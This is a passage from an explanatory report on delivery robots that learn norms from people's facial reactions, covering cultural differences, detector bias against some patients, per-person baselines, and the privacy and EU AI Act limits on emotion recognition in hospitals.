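Even if a robot read every face correctly, norms would still differ between cultures. *Foreign cultural norms are better accepted in the second language* (2025) had British and Chinese participants read statements typical of one culture or the other. British readers accepted 83% of the British statements and 69% of the Chinese ones, while Chinese readers accepted 89% of the Chinese statements and 61% of the British ones. Both groups accepted most of the other culture's norms, but not reliably enough for a robot to apply rules learned in one country to another without checking them.

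How strongly people mind an offence also varies. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) compared 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. The Chinese participants reported more discomfort at uncivil behaviour than those in the less collectivist countries and judged the offenders more immoral.

Mu and colleagues (2015) used scalp electrodes to compare how the brains of people in the United States and China respond to norm violations. They measured the N400, a dip in voltage about 400 milliseconds after something that doesn't fit its context, such as someone singing in a hospital. *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations* (2025) cites one earlier study, evidently Mu and colleagues', in which East Asians had a stronger N400 than European Americans in some regions of the brain, and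 another that found no such difference. The 2025 study used a larger sample of 375 Americans and Japanese to test the hypothesis that the difference appears mainly in carriers of certain variants of a gene. If culture's effect depends on genes, a robot can't assume that a person's country predicts how strongly their brain will respond. The studies did not involve robots, and the N400, like the ErrP, may reflect surprise instead of disapproval.

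### People whose faces show little

Barrett and colleagues' figure of 19% comes from healthy adults, so it may not hold for hospital patients. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the face and can make the voice quieter and flatter, so a robot may miss annoyance in both. A stroke or a damaged nerve can paralyse one side of the face. When the person tries to smile, only the other side moves, and a detector might mistake the lopsided result for a sneer of contempt.

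Autistic people differ widely, but many show fewer expressions or different ones. Some look away from people because eye contact is uncomfortable, so a robot that treated looking away as disapproval would misjudge them. Barrett and colleagues note that autistic people are often trained to recognise standard facial expressions, and that the skill transfers poorly to real life. Cui and colleagues give a similar warning about software trained on acted faces.

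Many people without a diagnosis also show little visible reaction, as some of the dance teachers did. If the robot learns only from visible reactions, it will learn the norms of the ward's most expressive people.

### Biased software

Companies have sold expression software on the assumption that facial expressions mean the same thing everywhere. Barrett and colleagues quote Microsoft's description of the eight emotions its service detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated". Nazanin Andalibi, an information scientist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that some algorithms associate Black faces with negative emotions no matter how much the person smiles.

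*Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) reports a bias check in which the network used to analyze the six million videos performed consistently across the demographic groups in an existing set of images. The check covered only the 16 expressions on which the network did best, out of the 28 it had learned. It also compared the network's labels with people's labels, and people have biases when they judge faces of other races.

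Suppose a detector wrongly finds a scowl on 5% of calm faces in one group of patients and on 15% in another. After 200 harmless passes by each group, the robot will have recorded about 10 false scowls from the first group and 30 from the second. If it avoids whatever seems to draw scowls, it will stay farther from the second group and perhaps bring their medicines later. Counting how many different people objected can keep one habitual scowler from misleading the robot, but it would not help here because the false scowls are spread over many patients.

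### Where the robot studies found their participants

Much of the evidence in the earlier sections comes from Europe and North America. Giuliani and colleagues' videos came from Germany and Austria, Yasuda's players from in and around Yale, and Lawrence's from a Canadian university. Many of the people who watched Cui and colleagues' taxi were computer science students. Robovie II, built in Japan, is an exception. Bremers and colleagues' 54 film viewers lived in several countries, but there were too few of them to compare countries.

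Eriksson and colleagues found much smaller differences between students and non-students in the same country than between people in different countries. If the same holds for reactions to robots, relying on students may be a smaller problem for robot studies than relying on a few countries. But student samples contain few people with Parkinson's disease, and the robot studies rarely involved anyone who was ill, frightened or dependent on the people around them.

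A robot trained on these participants and sent to a hospital in Jakarta, for example, might miss anger that looks different there, wait for angry remarks that people consider improper, and apply German ideas about who should give way in a corridor. It would miss more real anger, but its false alarms might not fall, so its alerts would become less reliable when it had more to learn.

### Training on one person, local data and baselines

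Of the remedies researchers have proposed or tried, training on the particular person works best in the published tests, but the robot needs examples of each person disapproving. It could ask people to act out their disapproval, but Barrett and colleagues found that posed and spontaneous expressions can differ substantially. It could offend people on purpose to record their spontaneous reactions, but no hospital would allow that. Or it could occasionally ask a nurse whether it did something wrong and, when the answer is "yes", save the preceding few seconds of video as an example. This might work for staff after some months, but not for a visitor who comes once.

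Local data should help especially with anger, since Chen and colleagues' classifiers did better within a culture than across cultures. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* also found that facial movements differ between image collections made in different countries. However, it isn't obvious which data count as local. Neighbouring regions tended to be more alike in Cowen and Keltner's videos, but each region often resembled the worldwide average more than any one neighbour. That suggests training a detector on faces from everywhere and then adjusting it with local examples, instead of using one built for a neighbouring country.

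Training a robot on local faces is not enough if the people who label them come from elsewhere. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 5,833 people in six countries copy expressions from photographs and rate in their own language what each one conveyed. A hospital could do something similar with its staff. Language also affects answers about norms. If people accept foreign norms more readily in their second language, a Chinese nurse may approve of things when the robot asks in English that she would reject in Chinese. In a large city, patients on a single ward may come from twenty countries, so no single set of local data fits them all.

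The last proposal is to compare people with themselves. The robot measures how far somebody's brows are usually lowered and how much this varies, then expresses the current reading as a distance from that baseline:

change = (current reading − usual reading) / usual variation

In this invented example, the software scores lowered brows from 0 to 5. A simple detector raises an alert at 2.0, while a baseline detector raises one when the score changes by more than 2.

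| Person | Usual reading | Usual variation | Current reading | Simple detector | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse who frowns when she concentrates | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 | Alert | 0.25, no alert |
| Visitor annoyed by the robot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Alert | 4, alert |
| Annoyed patient with Parkinson's disease | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No alert | 4, alert |
| The same patient, calm, when a light comes on | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No alert | 3, alert |

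The baseline corrects for the nurse's habit and catches the patient's small movement. But when a face moves less, a change in lighting or a measurement error is easier to mistake for a reaction, so patients with the stiffest faces would also cause the most false alarms. The closest test among the robot studies was Lawrence's, which used skin sensors instead of cameras and took each person's baseline from four minutes of reading. The delivery robot sees a visitor for perhaps ten seconds before it passes, and the visitor may already be reacting to its approach during that time.

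A baseline corrects only for how much people move their faces. It would help with the differences in intensity between Japan and the West, but not with anger that shows in the upper lip if the robot measures only brows. If a patient's face can't move, there is no change to measure, so the hospital would have to give them another way to object, such as a button by the bed or a nurse who asks.

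## What are the privacy costs of watching people's reactions, and what does the law allow?

A robot that reads faces takes information from people who, unlike a patient who presses a button to object, have not chosen to give it and may not know they are giving it. European Union law forbids hospitals to read their staff's faces in this way, with narrow exceptions. Hospitals may read the faces of patients and visitors under certain conditions, but some of those conditions make it harder for a robot to learn.

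### How much the robot has to watch

To avoid hitting people, a delivery robot only needs cameras or similar sensors that can detect when someone is in the way. To learn from people's reactions, it needs a clear view of each face. It also has to keep watching, because reactions can come early or late and it needs footage of each person's ordinary behavior as a baseline for comparison.

The robot can't record only the moments that matter, because it can't identify them in advance. With three people in the corridor on each of the 1,000 crossings in the earlier example, it would have to read 3,000 faces to catch 16 breaches, or nearly 190 faces per breach. If it kept a log, each of its 98 false alarms would falsely record that somebody disapproved.

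Most of the people these robots watch are bystanders. Someone who dislikes voice assistants can choose not to buy one, but a woman visiting her father in hospital can't avoid a robot in the corridor to his ward.

The robot also picks up a lot that has nothing to do with it. The coffee robot's customers spoke 732 sentences, and Stiber and colleagues judged only 52% of them relevant to the robot or its task. Those customers had agreed to the recording and were waiting for a drink. In a hospital corridor, the irrelevant speech might include a patient's diagnosis. Stiber and colleagues add that reactions which are noise for one purpose can be useful for another. They meant uses such as estimating people's trust in the robot, but a ward manager might use the same reactions to identify nurses who scowl at a consultant.

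### Workers' views, and masks

In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, about 70% opposed employers using AI to analyse employees' facial expressions, and 9% were in favour. Fewer (61%) opposed using AI to track workers' movements.

Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), in *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, surveyed 395 American adults about systems that infer workers' emotions. About half (51%) raised privacy concerns, 36% worried that employers would accept wrong inferences at face value, and 33% worried that the inferences would lead to unfair decisions about their jobs, with some people in more than one of these groups. About a third (32%) saw no benefit to themselves.

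Both surveys are American and concern employers who monitor workers. Neither covered robots that read faces to correct their own behaviour, which people might mind less. But a nurse can't tell by looking at a robot whether it reads her face to correct itself or to monitor her for the hospital.

People who know that a machine is reading them may hide what they feel. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for *Emotion AI at Work*. The workers saw emotion-reading systems as a deep violation of their privacy, and the researchers concluded that workers may deliberately control their expressions to keep their feelings private. On a ward, the people with most to lose, such as an agency nurse on a short contract, would probably do this first. The robot would keep learning from people who felt secure enough to show disapproval. Others might fake their reactions, like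 the visitor who scowls to keep the robot away from his door.

The coffee robot provides some evidence against this worry. Its customers had passed signs about the recording, yet they reacted visibly to all but one of its errors. However, they knew only that researchers were recording them. The robot itself didn't interpret their faces, and their jobs weren't at stake. The people who watched Cui and colleagues' taxi didn't know that a machine would learn from their faces. None of the robot studies described so far compared people who knew that a robot was reading their faces with people who did not, so the size of the effect is unknown. European law would require a hospital to tell people that a robot was reading their faces.

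### When a frown becomes an emotion

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, sets out the European Commission's interpretation of this definition. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the German network regulator's web page *Prohibited practices*, so the courts may interpret it differently.

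According to the guidelines, concluding that a person is happy is emotion recognition, but observing that the person is smiling is not. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but a system that concludes from a frown that an employee is angry with customers performs emotion recognition.

The delivery robot could therefore log "brows lowered" each time it passed someone, much as the broadcaster counts smiles. If it logged "disapproval", it would be making an inference. The act's examples of emotions include anger, disgust, contempt and satisfaction but not disapproval. However, the list is open-ended, and the Commission wants it read broadly. The Commission adds that nobody can avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude.

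A reaction mapping like the taxi's is a harder case because its output is a number rather than a named emotion. But the number is useful only as an estimate of what the person thought of the robot's action, and the act covers intentions as well as emotions. Engineers could argue that their robot had only learned to go around people when certain muscles move, but a court would probably consider what the number was for.

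Switching to another signal would rarely avoid the act's rules, because the act defines biometric data broadly. The Commission's examples include gestures, posture, voice, gait, typing rhythm, eye movements, heartbeat and EEG. Even if brain responses to errors reveal only surprise, the rules may cover them, since the act's list of emotions includes surprise. Written text does not count as biometric data, so software may analyse the tone of a typed complaint.

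### The nurses in the corridor

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include shops, museums, building sites and cars, and to cover contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. A hospital corridor is a workplace for nurses, cleaners and students on placement.

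The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers treatment with certified medical devices and help for people with conditions such as autism, but not monitoring staff for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers people's life and health, but not property. The hospital might argue that a robot which learns to keep its distance protects people's health. The Commission would then ask whether the hospital could achieve the same thing less intrusively, which it could do with a distance sensor.

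The ban on emotion recognition at work applies even when the intentions are good. For example, the Commission says it covers software that reads the emotional tone of a team's video calls to foster social awareness and prevent conflict. A company may use emotion recognition to train an employee if the results aren't shared with the personnel department and can't affect the employee's job. This exception doesn't cover a robot that learns manners from a nurse's frowns, because the robot is being trained, not the nurse.

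The Commission says the ban doesn't cover systems in the medical field, such as care robots, even if they sometimes read the emotions of medical staff who happen to be present. Assessing employees' emotions can't be the system's main purpose. The hospital must also use safeguards to avoid screening employees and make sure they don't suffer from any screening it can't avoid.

The delivery robot fits this description badly. It carries medicines but doesn't provide care, and interpreting visitors' scowls doesn't treat patients. The hospital could still argue that the robot was evaluating its own behavior, not the nurses. That argument would be weakest for the robot that learns best, one trained on the faces of the nurses it meets daily, because it would be aimed at employees. To stay within the opening, the robot would have to learn from visitors instead.

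The robot would also have to tell staff from visitors before reading anyone's face. It could look for uniforms, but some doctors wear their own clothes, and a visitor may be a nurse from another ward, still in uniform. Face recognition would work better, but it would create a new legal problem because it processes biometric data to identify people.

The ban still allows the hospital to ask staff what they think of the robot's behaviour. When a nurse tells the robot that it was rude, the robot is not inferring her emotions unless it also analyses her tone of voice.

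The proposal to put electrodes in factory helmets would face the same ban. The Commission allows employers to measure stress or concentration where a lapse would be dangerous, for example around hazardous machines or chemicals, but not to use the data for other purposes. A factory might therefore be able to use the readings to stop a robot arm when a worker is alarmed, but teaching the arm which movements people find rude would be another purpose.

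Education is the other banned area, so a coffee robot in a European university hallway could not infer students' annoyance either. The real robot, at an American university, did not infer annoyance itself; researchers interpreted the videos afterwards. The act also exempts AI systems made solely for scientific research, so laboratory studies can continue, but the exemption doesn't cover a hospital that buys the finished product.

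### Telling the daughter

The ban does not protect the patient's daughter, because she is neither working nor studying. The act classes emotion recognition used on her as high-risk, and its requirements for that category include risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight and a proper level of accuracy. Few of the detectors in the public tests were very accurate on a stranger's face.

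These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards explaining how manufacturers could meet them were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027. For AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before December 2027, the duties don't apply to that model, including units sold later, unless its design changes significantly. It isn't clear whether a robot's continued learning from people's faces counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

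The duty to inform people came sooner. According to the *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the act, whoever deploys an emotion recognition system must inform the people subjected to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the 2026 law kept the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Makers of generative AI got four extra months to mark the output of existing systems, but AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that this delay does not extend to the other transparency duties.

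So the hospital has to tell the daughter, perhaps with a sign at the entrance to the ward and another on the robot. Some patients won't be able to read the signs because they are asleep, confused or don't know the language. This duty doesn't require the hospital to ask the daughter's permission. If she reads the sign and objects, she can cut short her visit, or stay and try to keep her face still.

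The 2026 law also makes it easier to check for bias, such as a system wrongly detecting scowls more often on some patients' faces than on others. This may require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnic origin. Under the original act, only the makers of high-risk systems could process such data for this purpose. Hospitals and other users now can too, provided that anonymised or synthetic data isn't enough and that they delete the sensitive data afterwards.

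### Data-protection law

A system the ban doesn't cover may still break other laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The most important is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the 2026 law leaves unchanged. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data-protection authority published a decision fining a bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000, for using software to rate customers' emotions from recorded phone calls.

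The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that technical processing has extracted from someone's body or behaviour. Under the GDPR, the data must also make it possible to identify the person or confirm their identity. A robot that measures a stranger's eyebrows and then deletes the data can therefore be an emotion recognition system under the AI Act without handling biometric data as the GDPR defines it. Its video is still personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for recording it. Consent is a weak basis for staff, who may not feel free to refuse their employer. Footage from a ward may also contain health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

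The GDPR forbids processing biometric data to identify somebody unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Several methods that would help the robot learn better, such as counting how many different people object to an action, depend on recognising people. The hospital could ask everyone for explicit consent, but few visitors would stop to fill in a form for a delivery robot. Those who did would probably be the ones who like robots, so the robot would learn its norms from them.

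### Brain data

European law treats an electrode cap and a camera much alike, while some American laws single out neural data. In 2024, Colorado and California became the first states to add it to their general privacy laws. Both states define it as information from measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system.

Colorado requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, but neural data counts as sensitive only if the company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. That excludes brain signals a robot uses only to detect whether its user noticed an error. Colorado's privacy law also doesn't protect people in their role as employees, such as factory workers who wear helmets with electrodes.

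California's law does protect employees, and it has no identification requirement. People can tell a business to limit what it does with their neural data, though the business doesn't have to ask them first. The law covers only for-profit companies above a certain size, so it leaves out many hospitals. It counts a person's brain response to a rude robot as neural data, but not anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a video of her frowning, although the frown is probably better evidence of what she thinks.

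In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It warns against employers using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or build profiles of workers, and asks for explicit consent and full transparency. The experts who drafted it were also concerned about data such as eye movements, which can reveal mental states without measuring the brain.

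### Tape, agreements and neckbands

Few robot studies describe how they protected bystanders. Stiber and colleagues did more than most in their study of a coffee robot. They taped off an area around the robot and put up signs there and on the hallway doors, explaining that stepping over the line meant agreeing to be recorded. One camera measured distances and detected people entering the area by comparing its current depth image with an earlier one of the empty space. The system never stored that camera's video. Customers gave consent on the touchscreen before ordering, and the researchers kept only the recordings they had consent for.

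This protected people who stayed outside the line from the cameras but not from the microphone, which sometimes picked up passers-by talking to a customer. The researchers left those voices out of their analysis. Groups of up to seven people shared one touchscreen, and Stiber and colleagues don't explain how each member of a group gave consent. Some customers read the consent form to pass the time after an error, which suggests they hadn't read it closely before agreeing to it. The researchers also used the recordings, along with email addresses, to identify customers who had come back.

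A taped line also works only if the robot stays in one place. The zone around a delivery robot would move with it and pass over everyone in the corridor.

The organisers of the ERR@HRI competitions had to protect the people whose reactions they were sharing with other researchers. In the first two editions, they shared only measurements from the recordings, such as facial movements and voice features. For the third, Parreira and colleagues released the webcam videos without anonymising them, so that teams could train on raw images. The teams had to sign an agreement to keep the videos secure, use them only for the competition and not pass them on. Nine teams from six countries signed up.

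An agreement like this lets the organisers hold someone responsible for a leak, but it can't retrieve the leaked copies. The people in the videos remain recognisable, and many were presumably filmed at home. Sharing only measurements instead of videos avoids this, but a file showing that participant 12 lowered her brows whenever the robot spoke still describes one person's reactions. Sharing only measurements also limits what other researchers can discover, so the organisers changed their approach.

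A hospital could process the video on the robot and delete it within seconds, as the coffee robot's system did with its depth images, so that there would be no video to leak. However, the robot would still infer what people felt, and the AI Act's ban applies to the inference, whether or not anyone stores the images. A log without pictures can also identify a person. If it shows disapproval in the corridor at three in the morning, when only one nurse was on duty, colleagues could tell whose it was. Deleting the video also means nobody could check later whether a scowl was real, or whether the detector misreads some patients more than others.

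Some sensors, such as the neck-worn camera, avoid filming the face from the front. The camera records the wearer and hardly anyone else, but its software reconstructs the whole face, so it does little to keep the wearer's feelings private. Only people who agree to wear it provide data, although an employer could make it part of the uniform.

| Safeguard | Whom or what it protects | What it fails to protect |
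|---|---|---|
| Taped zone and consent screen | People who stay outside the line | Passers-by near the microphone, and anyone near a robot that moves |
| Agreement on sharing videos | Participants, as long as every team keeps its word | Participants' faces after a leak |
| Sharing measurements only | Participants' faces | The record of how each person reacted |
| Processing on the robot | The video | People's feelings, and anyone the detector misreads |
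| Neck-worn camera | Bystanders | The wearer's expression, and workers who can't refuse to wear it |

A bystander who objects to being watched has no good way to refuse. The hospital could hand out badges that tell the robot to ignore the wearer's face, but the robot would first have to look at everyone to find the badges. Staff might also hesitate to wear one in front of the consultant who bought the robot.
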